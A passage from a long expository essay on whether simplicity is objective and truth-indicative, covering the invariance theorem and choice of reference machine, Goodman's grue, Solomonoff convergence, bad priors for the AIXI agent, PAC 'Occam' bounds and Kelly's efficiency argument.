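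Saillenfest and Dessalles attribute the failure partly to the small size of the expected effect. But their formula predicts a difference of 3.8 bits for Schmidt's book, where the prediction failed, which is not much smaller than the 4.6 bits for Durand's, where it succeeded. They add that some people may have thought a thief would avoid the conspicuous opening pages. This is plausible, but it came from informal conversations after the experiment.

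The theory can therefore make predictions in advance, but its distinctive ones have had little testing so far. A stricter test would measure the observer's machine separately, before collecting any judgements. Dessalles has a partial method for this. He estimates how complex each American president is for an ordinary observer by ranking the presidents by number of search results, so that the most prominent gets the shortest code. Researchers could fix such scores first and then check whether they predict which coincidences people find surprising.

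## Does a formal measure depend on the language chosen?

Dessalles lets the reference machine differ between observers. Most people who use Kolmogorov complexity want a measure that is the same for everyone, and they rely on a theorem that limits how much the choice of machine can affect it.

### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U is universal, some program makes it behave exactly like V. Such a program is an *interpreter* for V, and we can write c for the length in bits of the shortest one. If p is the shortest program that prints x on V, then the interpreter followed by p prints x on U. Therefore

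K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter for U that runs on V, of length c′, gives the same inequality with the machines swapped. Neither constant depends on x, so the two values of K differ by at most the larger of c and c′.

For a string whose complexity runs into the millions, a constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters. For two short hypotheses it can reverse the ranking:

| | On machine U | On machine V |
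|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 20 bits | 35 bits |
| Hypothesis B | 30 bits | 25 bits |
| Prior odds | 1,024 : 1 for A | 1,024 : 1 for B |

The theorem allows this if the interpreter for U on V takes 15 bits and the one for V on U takes at least 5. In general, changing the machine can shift the gap between two hypotheses by up to c + c′ bits. Here it shifts by 20, from 10 bits in favour of A to 10 in favour of B.

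Real interpreters are much longer than 15 bits. John Tromp's interpreter for the binary lambda calculus, a language designed to have very short programs, is a little over 200 bits long. Interpreters for everyday programming languages often run to many thousands of lines. A shift of 200 bits multiplies the odds by about 10⁶⁰. Program lengths in two ordinary languages may differ by far less than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

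Anyone can also build a machine that favours a particular string. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a record of a million coin tosses, which has a prior of about 2^(−1,000,000) on an ordinary machine. A new machine prints this record if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the new machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is universal, and it gives the record a complexity of one bit and a prior above one half. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an interpreter for the new machine on the ordinary one must contain the whole record, which makes it about a million bits long.

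### Hypotheses short enough for the constant to matter

Soklakov (2002), in *Complexity analysis for algorithmically simple strings*, argues that the hypotheses people care about most are short, and points out that schoolchildren can often understand the greatest scientific discoveries. People who see 1, 2, 3, 4 in an intelligence test agree that 5 comes next, but Kolmogorov complexity can't justify this answer unless someone specifies the machine. It also can't show that Kepler's ellipses are simpler than Copernicus's epicycles (circles that move on other circles), because the epicycles have the shorter program on some machines.

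A change of machine could reverse the ranking more easily in the number example than in the epicycle example. The rule n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) also produces 1, 2, 3, 4, but continues with 29. It is perhaps a few dozen bits longer than "add one", so a modest change of machine could make it the shorter rule. If the epicycles need ten extra circles, each with three adjustable numbers of ten bits, the older theory is 300 bits longer, and only a machine whose two interpreters total more than 300 bits could make it the shorter theory.

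Soklakov thinks that people can compare short hypotheses because each person's brain serves as a reference machine. Brains are not identical, but he considers them similar enough for people to agree on most comparisons. On this view, judged simplicity is formal simplicity on a machine that nobody has yet described. The learning experiments suggest that describing it would be hard, because basic terms that predict difficulty in one domain often fail to do so in another. Agreement between people would not show that the simpler hypothesis is more probable, since everyone might share the same bias.

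### Green, grue and gruesome machines

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary words. In his example, an emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

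In English, "grue" looks more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions observation. For a speaker whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue if already observed and green if not, it is the definition of "green" that mentions observation: "grue if already observed, and bleen if not".

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies this to programs. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Neth's Python program for printing zeros forever has two lines, while his program for ten zeros followed by endless ones has six. A "gruesome" machine can be built by making an ordinary machine swap 0 and 1 in its output from the eleventh digit on. On this machine, the short program for endless zeros prints ten zeros followed by endless ones, so the second sequence has the shorter program.

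Describing the gruesome machine in the ordinary machine's language requires an arbitrary number, ten. Describing the ordinary machine in the gruesome machine's language requires the same number, because relative to that language the ordinary machine swaps the digits. The number is therefore not a good reason to reject the gruesome machine. The interpreters are also very short in both directions, since each only has to count to ten and then swap the digits. Neth concludes that without a reason to prefer the natural machine, the Solomonoff prior gives us no reason to expect another zero.

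### Attempts to find a natural machine

Using the smallest universal machine still leaves a choice of language, because size can be measured in different ways. One could count the internal states and symbols of a Turing machine, or the bits in an interpreter written in the lambda calculus, and the smallest machine by one count may not be the smallest by the other. Very small machines also tend to need long, elaborate encodings of their programs.

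Another proposal is to accept only machines that have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, object that this only moves the problem to the choice of the agreed machine. Soklakov's remedy has the same problem. He restricts the candidates to a class in which more complex machines have correspondingly shorter programs, so that machine complexity plus program length stays constant. But he measures each machine's complexity on an arbitrarily chosen universal machine, and each choice has its own "natural" class.

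Müller tries to do without a starting point by weighting machines according to how easily other machines can imitate them. His rigged machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. To look for such weights, he feeds random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some machine would, possibly a different one, so we can treat each bit as a step from one machine to the next. The process avoids steps to machines that are no longer universal. If the share of time spent at each machine settled in the long run, these shares would be natural weights. Averaging over all machines with these weights would give every string a probability that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

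Müller proves that no such weights exist. He constructs an infinite series of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability ½, the second to the third with probability ¾, the third to the fourth with probability ⅞, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a process that reaches the first machine has at least about a 29% chance of following the series forever and never coming back. The shares therefore can't settle to fixed values. He compares this to a computer virus, because each machine is a slightly modified copy of the one before.

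The weights do exist for some restricted sets of machines. But each such set has alternatives that differ only in how the outputs are named, and their weights are just as good. Müller argues that every attempt to remove the choice of machine will fail for this reason, because anyone who describes a physical object with a string must first choose an encoding. One physicist may describe a box of gas by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another lists the velocities first. Translating between the two lists is a renaming of strings. The gruesome machine is also an ordinary machine with renamed outputs. Müller has not proved that every attempt must fail, but none of the proposals above avoids this problem.

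The physicist Luigi Scorzato restricts the concepts a theory may use instead of restricting the machine. Critics of formal simplicity often say that any theory becomes trivially short in a suitable language. In *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, Scorzato (2012) replies that the concepts needed for this are not always measurable. His example is a theory of billiard balls that move chaotically, so that tiny differences in their starting positions soon lead to entirely different paths. He shows that nobody can measure the concepts that would naturally make this theory extremely short.

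Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, gives an easier example. A neural network with a huge number of parameters sorts pictures into cats and dogs. If we define a quantity that is near 0 for pictures the network classifies as cats and near 1 for dogs, the whole network reduces to a rule with one parameter, which answers "dog" if the quantity is above ½. But changes too small for anyone to see can switch the network from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog", so nobody could measure the quantity by looking at the picture. Scorzato defines the complexity of a theory as the length of its shortest formulation in any language, provided that the formulation includes the link to measurable quantities. The one-parameter rule leaves out that link, so its length doesn't count as the network's complexity.

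This rules out the crudest abbreviations, but Scorzato grants that he has not proved that a very short, measurable formulation of the network is impossible. We can therefore only estimate complexity from the shortest known formulation. His requirement also doesn't seem to exclude "grue", since anyone who can recognise colours and knows which emeralds people have already observed can tell whether an emerald is grue. If we may choose the best language for each theory separately, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short.

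### Do the predictions converge?

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually reply that the choice of machine matters only at first. Suppose the data come from a computable source μ, meaning that some program can calculate the true probability of each next bit. The prior gives μ a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so the probability M(x) of any data x is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x). From this Solomonoff derived a limit on the total error in 1978, which Rathmanner and Hutter state as follows:

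Σ E[(M(next bit) − μ(next bit))²] < K(μ) ln 2 + constant

The sum runs over all time steps and both possible values of the next bit, and E is the average over the data that the source might produce. If K(μ) is 100 bits and we ignore the constant, the total is below 69.3. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.1² for each of the two possible bits, which makes 0.02, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions can be this bad. On a machine with a 1,000-bit interpreter, K(μ) may rise to 1,100 bits, which would raise the limit to about 38,000. Since the total is finite on either machine, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

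The main assumption is that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter relax it a little by showing that M also does well in an uncomputable environment if some computable predictor does. But one can't tell from the bound when the errors will occur. They calculate that after n emeralds, all green, the probability that the next one is a different colour is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This tends to zero as n grows, but that factor depends on the machine, and on a gruesome machine it can be enormous.

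Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence, we can choose a machine that predicts whatever continuation we like. They suggest putting all relevant prior knowledge, perhaps the whole of science, before the data. This makes the sequence long, so the choice of machine should make little difference to the prediction.

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why the order of the choices matters. If we fix two machines and then collect more and more data, the complexity per bit becomes the same on both, but if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the machines, the two complexities can differ by any amount. All of science is also a finite record, so some machines would fit it well and still predict something absurd for tomorrow. The suggestion works only for someone who has already excluded such machines. Even with two fixed machines, Neth notes that the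 predictions converge only with probability 1, so there are some sequences on which they never converge.

Sterkenburg also doubts that the theorem has much to do with simplicity. If μ has any positive weight w, the same argument works with log₂(1/w) in place of K(μ). A prior could give a billion complicated hypotheses more weight than any simple one, and its predictions would still converge as long as it gave every computable source some weight. He also points out that we can construct exactly the same class of priors from random inputs other than fair coin tosses, in which case a program's weight need not be 2 to the minus its length. The convergence result therefore supports keeping an open mind about all computable hypotheses, as Epicurus advised, rather than Ockham's preference for simple ones.

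Neth's main objection concerns priors that someone could actually use. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, and its defenders reply that we can approximate it. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable prior, there is a computable sequence in which the prior never gives the correct next bit a probability above ½. We can construct it by computing the prior's prediction for the next bit, writing down the less probable bit (or 0 if they are equally probable), and repeating. For the prior that treats all sequences as tosses of a fair coin, this sequence is all zeros. After a million zeros, that prior still gives the next zero a probability of ½, while another computable prior might give it a probability of 1.

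Two approximations of the Solomonoff prior can rule out different sequences, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that such priors may even move towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior can therefore have guaranteed convergence or a usable prior, but not both. This is a good objection to calling the usable versions universal, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations will in fact disagree. Neth grants that we could require all approximations to agree on which sequences are impossible, but they would then rule out some computable sequences in advance. A statistician may accept this, since any computable prior has to do so anyway.

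### Bad priors for a system that acts

Data can correct a bad prior in a system that only predicts, because the system observes the next bit whatever it predicted. But a system that acts observes only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can then do permanent damage. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight, as the Solomonoff prior does for sequences, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

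Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any rule, such as "do nothing". It can put about 99% of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward after the first departure, and the other 1% on the usual mixture of all environments. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this counts as a universal prior. While AIXI follows the rule, the two predict the same observations, so the evidence never changes the 99%. Departing from the rule has an expected reward of at most 1% of the maximum. If the rule is "do nothing", AIXI therefore does nothing for as long as the expected reward of doing so is above 1%.

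For example, suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior, AIXI will keep to the rule and average one third per bit, although random guessing would average one half.

Requiring short interpreters would not exclude this prior. With the threshold at 1%, Leike and Hutter's machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. An interpreter in the other direction has to specify the rule, the threshold and the ordinary machine, all of which can be short. Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m actions. Its machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before they reach the environment, so all actions have the same expected reward. This machine is easier to reject, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

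The choice of machine also affects how we rate such agents. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring intelligence by an agent's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that for a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to the choice of machine.

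*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still presents bad priors as a problem for AIXI, and suggests making the agent explore by sometimes trying actions that its current beliefs don't favour. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Exploration can remove the long-run dependence on the choice of machine, but Leike and Hutter warn that an agent may then have to take actions that it already expects to be dangerous or to severely reduce its reward. If the prior was right and such an action ends all future reward, the agent can't benefit from having learned this.

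### How objective is formal simplicity?

Data can outweigh the choice of machine when the hypotheses fit them differently. For the coin that landed heads in 80 of 100 tosses, the biased hypothesis saves about 0.28 bits per toss compared with the fair one. If two machines have 1,000-bit interpreters for each other, switching machines can shift the comparison by at most 2,000 bits, and about 7,200 tosses with the same proportion of heads are enough to outweigh that. In such cases most of the objectivity comes from the likelihoods, and the simplicity prior only affects how soon people agree.

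A simplicity prior is most useful when the hypotheses fit the data equally well, so that only their difference in K separates them. If that difference is much larger than the length of the interpreters needed to translate between any machines that anyone would seriously propose, the ranking is objective for practical purposes. For example, Müller's million coin tosses are complex on every machine that an ordinary one can simulate with an interpreter of, say, 10,000 bits. But in a comparison as close as the one between many-worlds and collapse theories, the choice of machine may well decide which is simpler.

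Formal simplicity is therefore objective only once someone has chosen a machine, or at least a limited range of machines. The theorems do not justify that choice, and the gruesome machine shows that having a short interpreter does not either. The formal measure has one advantage over judged simplicity, because people can state the machine before they see the data, while nobody can yet write down the reference machine in a person's head. Others can then work out how much a formal ranking depends on the machine chosen.

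## Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, it would still be an open question whether simpler hypotheses are true more often. Richard Swinburne thinks they are, and his argument for God's existence depends on this claim. His thesis, as quoted in Adolf Grünbaum's *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007), is that among theories of equal scope that fit the data and our background knowledge equally well, "the simplest is most probably true".

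The philosopher Kevin Kelly (2005) explains in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* why it is puzzling that a preference for simplicity could help us find the truth. A thermometer gives us information about the temperature only because its reading changes with the temperature. Someone who always bets on simplicity makes the same bet however complex the truth is, so the preference is like a thermometer whose reading never changes. Anyone who wants to justify the preference must either explain where the information comes from or show that the preference is useful in some other way.

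### Very long hypotheses must be improbable

One argument that very long hypotheses must be improbable uses only the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. In an endless list of hypotheses, at most one of which is true, no more than 99 can have a probability above 1%, because 100 would push the total past 1. Similarly, however small a threshold we choose, only finitely many hypotheses can have a probability above it. There are only finitely many hypotheses of each length, so we can list them from shortest to longest, and beyond some length every hypothesis must be at or below the threshold.

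This argument never uses length and works for a list in any order, so it doesn't prove Occam's razor. We also can't use it to decide which of two particular hypotheses to prefer. Suppose there is one hypothesis of each length. One prior gives ½ to the 1-bit hypothesis, ¼ to the 2-bit hypothesis and so on. Another gives ½ to the 1,000-bit hypothesis, ¼ to the 999-bit hypothesis and so on down to 1 bit, then starts again from 2,000 bits with the remaining probability. Both priors add up to 1 and fall towards zero as length increases, but under the second, the longer of any two hypotheses up to 1,000 bits is more probable.

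The argument also leaves open how fast the probabilities must fall. If the hypothesis in place n gets 1/(n(n + 1)), the thousandth has a prior of about one in a million, but if it gets 2⁻ⁿ, the thousandth's prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The only thing the argument establishes about length is that a prior can favour the shorter of two hypotheses every time, while no prior can always favour the longer, because there is a shortest hypothesis but no longest one.

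A Bayesian can give simple theories higher priors, but Kelly points out that the same move would "explain" any other bias. The flexibility penalty favours the less flexible theory even at equal priors, but Kelly replies that the choice of equal priors already contains the bias. Suppose theory S can be true in only one way and theory C in ten, and the data rule out everything except S and one version of C. If S and C both start at ½, each version of C starts at 1/20, and the data leave odds of 10 to 1 for S. If each of the eleven possibilities starts at 1/11, the data leave even odds. We can't use the data to decide whether to give equal priors to the theories or to their versions. In a conference abstract, *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth* (2005), Kelly similarly objects that defenders of algorithmic information theory have not explained why a bias towards simplicity should help us find the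 truth better than other biases.

### A bound from learning theory

Computer scientists have an argument that needs no priors. Suppose a learner sees m mushrooms, each labelled as poisonous or not, and looks for a rule that gets all of them right. The learner considers only rules of b bits, so there are at most 2ᵇ candidates. The argument concerns how large m must be before a rule that fits all the mushrooms will probably work on new ones.

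1. Call a rule *bad* if it misclassifies at least a fraction ε of all mushrooms. A bad rule gets a random mushroom right with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent ones with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. The probability that at least one bad rule fits all m examples is no more than the sum of these probabilities over all candidates, which is at most 2ᵇ(1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this is at most 2ᵇ e^(−εm). To keep it below a chosen risk δ, the learner needs

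m ≥ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

There are about a million 20-bit rules. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), choosing among them takes only about 169 mushrooms, which is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.1. Without the approximation in step 3, 161 would be enough. Each extra bit adds about seven mushrooms, so 1,000-bit rules need nearly 7,000.

"Occam's Razor", a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, showed that a learner will probably predict well if it can compress the labels of its examples into a rule whose length grows more slowly than the number of examples. The rule doesn't have to be the shortest one that fits, which can take an impractical amount of computing to find.

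The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof works because there are few short rules, and that their shortness is irrelevant. The derivation above uses b only to count candidates. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p up to the number of examples. With 169 examples there are 39 such primes, and so 39 candidates. The chance that any of them has an error of 0.1 or more and still fits every example is below one in a million, so the guarantee is far stronger than for the 20-bit rules. But the candidates are huge. The number of the third one, for p = 5, has 2,185 digits.

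These rules are arguably not complex, since "rule number 5^(5^5)" is a short description that a short program could use to run the rule. Shalizi's argument still holds, because he adds that a random selection of equally few rules would do just as well, and most rules in a random selection have no such formula. But we can give the members of any small set short names, and six bits are enough to number 39 rules. The bound therefore applies to hypotheses that are short in *some* language, as long as the learner chose the language before seeing the examples.

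Daniel Herrmann takes the objection further in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), where "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee derived above. He proves a parallel theorem for a learner that considers only the most complex hypotheses in a class. He argues that if the original theorem justified Occam's razor, this one would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that the two learners are not in the same position. There may be no most complex hypotheses to choose, because one can usually write the same rule in longer and longer ways. More importantly, a small set of candidates is useless unless one of them fits. Herrmann assumes that the class contains enough hypotheses similar to the true one. A learner who starts with short rules doesn't need this assumption, because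 they can gradually raise the limit on length until they reach the true rule. A learner who starts with Shalizi's primes will probably never find a rule that fits, unless they somehow know that primes are relevant.

But Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simple hypotheses are more credible. Length is a convenient way to organise the search, but any other whole-number score with a lowest value could in principle replace it. Shalizi has since commented that Herrmann's learners look well defined to him, though, like the original learners, they depend on how one writes the hypotheses down.

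The "no free lunch" theorem explains the limits of the bound. Suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds and 256 possible rules for labelling them. After the learner has seen the labels of seven kinds, exactly two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally probable at the start, each of the remaining two has a probability of one half, regardless of which is shorter. This is compatible with the bound, because a short rule would almost never fit a large set of random labels. The probability that at least one of a million 20-bit rules fits 169 random labels, for example, is at most 2⁻¹⁴⁹. The bound therefore supports a conclusion when a short rule fits a lot of data, but it can't guarantee that one will fit.

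Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, thinks that learning theory still supports a more modest principle. He measures the complexity of a class of hypotheses, rather than of a single hypothesis, by the largest number of points that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane score 3. Sine curves have only one adjustable number but can do this for arbitrarily many points, so they count as infinitely complex. If the class is simple enough for the amount of data, a hypothesis's errors on the examples are a good guide to its errors on new cases. A learner who wants this assurance must use a simpler class and accept a worse fit. If the class is too simple for the truth, the learner will probably notice, because even the best hypothesis in it will make many errors.

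This justifies a method without assuming that the truth is simple, but it doesn't make the shorter of two particular hypotheses more probable. Sterkenburg notes that the 95% assurance about errors applies before the learner draws the sample, and that it takes a further step to conclude anything about the rule the learner ends up with.

A theory can also predict well without being true. Kelly remarks that even if God handed us the true theory, we might predict better with a false one. If the true theory has many adjustable numbers and we have little data, we will estimate those numbers poorly, and a false theory with fewer of them may predict more accurately on average.

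### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own justification concerns the route to the truth. In his analogy, a driver lost in a small town asks a resident the way home, and the resident directs her to the highway. This is the right advice for every stranger, even though the resident doesn't know where any of them live. Drivers who ignore it will probably have to turn round and come back.

Kelly's scientific example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when it will stop. A follower of Occam's razor always answers that the total is the number seen so far, so she changes her mind at most once per particle. Suppose a rival who has seen two particles answers "three". If no particle appears for long enough, he must go back to "two", or he would never reach the truth if the total is two. If a third particle then appears, he has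 to say "three" again. After that first guess of "three", he has changed his mind twice and she has changed hers once. Kelly argues that the same reasoning applies when scientists add terms to an equation or causes to a model, because a small effect can go undetected for any length of time.

Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, explains how Kelly's argument applies to Goodman's emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are green until some unknown date and blue afterwards. Someone who starts with "all green" switches hypotheses at most once, when a blue emerald turns up. Someone who starts with "blue from 2050" may have to switch to "all green" after 2050 and switch again when a blue emerald turns up. The number of switches doesn't depend on whether the hypotheses are stated in terms of "green" or "grue", which is an advantage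 over program length as a measure of simplicity.

Kelly's argument depends on which possibilities are on the list. Suppose instead that emeralds either turn blue in 2050 and stay blue, or follow that pattern until some unknown date and have the opposite colour from then on. "All green" is still on this list, as the case where the date is 2050. But the person who starts with "blue from 2050" changes his mind at most once, while the person who starts with "all green" may have to change his mind twice. Kelly treats the list as part of the problem given to scientists, so they can't use his argument to choose which list to start from.

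Fitzpatrick's main objection is that Kelly's argument gives us no confidence in the next prediction. Engineers judge an aircraft safe by the accepted theory of aerodynamics. A grue-like variant of the theory fits all past flights equally well but predicts that such aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly can say that adopting the variant risks an unnecessary change of mind, but this gives passengers no reason to expect the plane to stay up. Kelly's guarantee also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that followers of Occam's razor will change their minds less often on average. And it doesn't apply to theories that no data could distinguish.

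In a note also called *Occam's Razor*, Shalizi says he is very partial to Kelly's idea because it is almost the only justification of the razor he knows that neither begs the question nor changes the subject. He finds some of the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster" less than compelling, but expects this can be fixed. Better definitions would not answer Fitzpatrick's objection, since Kelly never claims that the simplest theory is probably true.

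### The record of simple theories

Even if no theorem connects simplicity with truth, experience might, though the evidence is mixed. Newton's and Maxwell's laws are short and cover an enormous range of phenomena. But Shalizi thinks experience flatly contradicts the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and recent science gives him some support. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Lombrozo and Grünwald, point to the success of extremely complex models in predicting the shapes of proteins and forecasting the climate. They also say that people in finance, engineering and computer science sometimes overlook simpler models that would be more accurate. In their view, simplicity improves predictions when the simplifying assumptions are right and harms them when they are wrong.

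We can't tell whether simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true by counting past successes, because the historical record is not a random sample. In *Simplicity is not truth-indicative*, Bruce Edmonds argues that people tend to patch a failed theory instead of starting again. Suppose 100 true theories and 100 false ones start out equally long. The true ones pass their tests unchanged, while people add a few exceptions to each false one to save it. The longer theories are now all false, although length was unrelated to truth at the start. In such a record it is sensible to distrust long theories, but only because their extra length comes from past failures, so the same distrust would be unjustified for a long theory that nobody had patched.

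Other kinds of selection probably exaggerate the success of simple theories. Scientists tend to try simple theories first, work on problems where they can make progress with them, and teach the ones that succeeded. A fair test would need a random sample of questions where rival answers fitted the early evidence equally well and later evidence showed which was right, but nobody seems to have assembled such a sample.

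Machine learning provides some evidence that depends less on the habits of scientists. Keinath-Esmail and Louis report that neural networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. Averaged over all possible logical functions, these networks do no better than chance, yet they do very well on the data people give them. Those data must therefore have a lot of simple structure. But people choose the data, and they rarely train a network on data they expect to have no pattern.

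In *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, the philosopher John Norton argues that no general principle connects simplicity with truth, and that appeals to simplicity are shorthand for background facts. Lombrozo's alien diseases fit this view, because the number of causes was a good guide to probability only when the diseases were rare. In a similar example from Dubova and colleagues, we can reasonably assume that an untested drug has no effect until someone finds one, but not that aspirin has no side effects, because we already know that aspirin affects the body.

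### When "simpler" only means "more probable"

Defining "simpler" as "more probable" makes Occam's razor certain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, calls this *trivial simplicity*. His example is a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be the murderer. If half of them are men, "the murderer is a man" needs one bit of evidence. If eight people fit the description "a man with brown hair and a dog", the claim that the murderer is one of them needs about seven bits. One could call the first claim simpler because it needs fewer bits, but then "simpler claims are more probable" is true by definition and doesn't help identify the murderer.

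This mistake is easy to make because an efficient code assigns short descriptions to whatever its user already thinks probable. For someone who is sure witches cause most misfortunes, witchcraft has a very short description. Occam's razor is a substantive claim only if the measure of simplicity could turn out to be a bad guide to truth.

### Statements and programs

Under the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Applying this rule to statements is another mistake. Each program specifies all the observations, whereas a statement such as "it will rain tomorrow" leaves almost all of them unspecified, so it is true under many programs. Its probability is the total weight of those programs and does not depend on the statement's length.

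A statement's length doesn't determine its probability. If you toss four fair coins, "all four land heads" and "at least one lands heads" are about equally long, but their probabilities are 1/16 and 15/16. "The coin that the mayor's youngest cousin tossed last Tuesday landed heads" is much longer than either and has a probability of ½. A short statement can also be extremely improbable. "The world runs on the alphabetically first program with a Kolmogorov complexity of a trillion bits" takes one line, but the program it refers to has a weight of around 2 to the minus a trillion. The statement identifies this program without giving any way to compute it.

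The rule does give a lower limit on a statement's prior when the statement amounts to a recipe for producing observations. "Each number is one more than the last" translates directly into a short program, so its prior is at least the weight of that program. "God exists" is not a recipe for anyone's observations, so we can't infer from the length of the sentence that its prior is high or low.

Adding a detail to a statement never makes it more probable. "A man with a dog" can't be more probable than "a man". This follows from the rules of probability under any prior, even one that favours long programs, so it is not evidence for Occam's razor.

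### Can the theory be shortened?

General relativity seems to be a problem for anyone who judges theories by their length. A textbook on it is much longer and harder than one on Newton's theory of gravity, yet general relativity is more accurate. One proposal is that length matters less than whether we can shorten a theory without losing what it explains. Neither theory can easily be shortened this way, so neither should lose credit for its length.

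This proposal is needed because people can hide data inside a theory. On 20 March, the height of the midday sun in degrees and the latitude add up to about 90, so at Anchorage, which is at 61° north, the sun reaches about 29°. A rival theory lists the measurements from a hundred other cities and adds that at Anchorage the sun is directly overhead. This theory fits the past data better than the true rule because it reproduces every measurement error. If the true rule has only an even chance of matching each measurement exactly, the measurements are 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable under the rival theory. But we can shorten that theory greatly by replacing the hundred entries with the rule, and we can delete the clause about Anchorage without affecting the fit.

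This test is useful in practice, and it matches the earlier verdict on intelligent falling, where we could remove the mind and keep the law. It is less useful as a replacement for length, because nobody has precisely defined "without losing what it explains" and it doesn't rank two theories that both pass. The result also depends on the language used to state the theory. We can delete a clause from "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", but not from "all emeralds are grue".

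General relativity is also compatible with preferring shorter descriptions, even if it takes more bits to state than Newton's theory. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. If the measurement has a standard error of one arcsecond and the errors follow a bell curve, this one result favours general relativity by a factor of e^(43²/2), or about 1,330 bits. General relativity could therefore take a thousand more bits to state than Newton's theory and still give a shorter total description of the theory and data. A defender of Newton could explain the result by adding an unseen planet, but specifying its mass and orbit would make the description longer.

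### When simplicity is a useful sign of truth

Simplicity is most useful as a tie-breaker between hypotheses that fit the evidence about equally well and are equally specific. If they differ in fit, a modest amount of data can outweigh a large difference in length, as with Mercury. If one is a vague statement and the other a complete model, comparing their lengths is meaningless.

People also need to choose a measure of simplicity that suits the subject, and to choose it before they see the data. Counting causes works where causes are rare and independent. Counting the terms in an equation works where past equations with few terms have predicted new data well, as they often have in physics. In both cases background knowledge justifies the measure, and without it simplicity is a much weaker guide.

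The number of candidate rules also matters. A 20-bit rule that fits 169 examples is impressive only if the learner was limited to a million rules from the start. If the learner tried a thousand languages and kept the one that made the rule shortest, there were up to a thousand times as many candidates. That adds about ten bits, so the learner needs about 70 more examples for the same guarantee.

Even where simplicity is evidence that a hypothesis is true, it may be weaker evidence than the Solomonoff prior implies. Suppose that in some field, when two hypotheses fitted the data equally well, the shorter one has turned out to be right four times out of five. That supports odds of about 4 to 1 for the shorter hypothesis in the next case, whereas the Solomonoff prior gives it odds of more than 1,000 to 1 if it is only ten bits shorter. The record would also cover only the kind of hypotheses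 that people in the field normally propose, so it may not apply to a system that searches billions of hypotheses for the shortest.

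## What happens when a system searches hard for the shortest hypothesis?

A preference for short hypotheses can work well when scientists choose between two or three serious proposals, but fail when a system searches billions of candidates for the shortest. Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure, in which a measure that stands in for a goal becomes a worse guide to that goal when someone optimises the measure. The economist Charles Goodhart stated an early version in 1975, about statistical regularities that policymakers try to use for control. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. At first this produces more good research, but later the researchers repeatedly publish the same paper with small changes.

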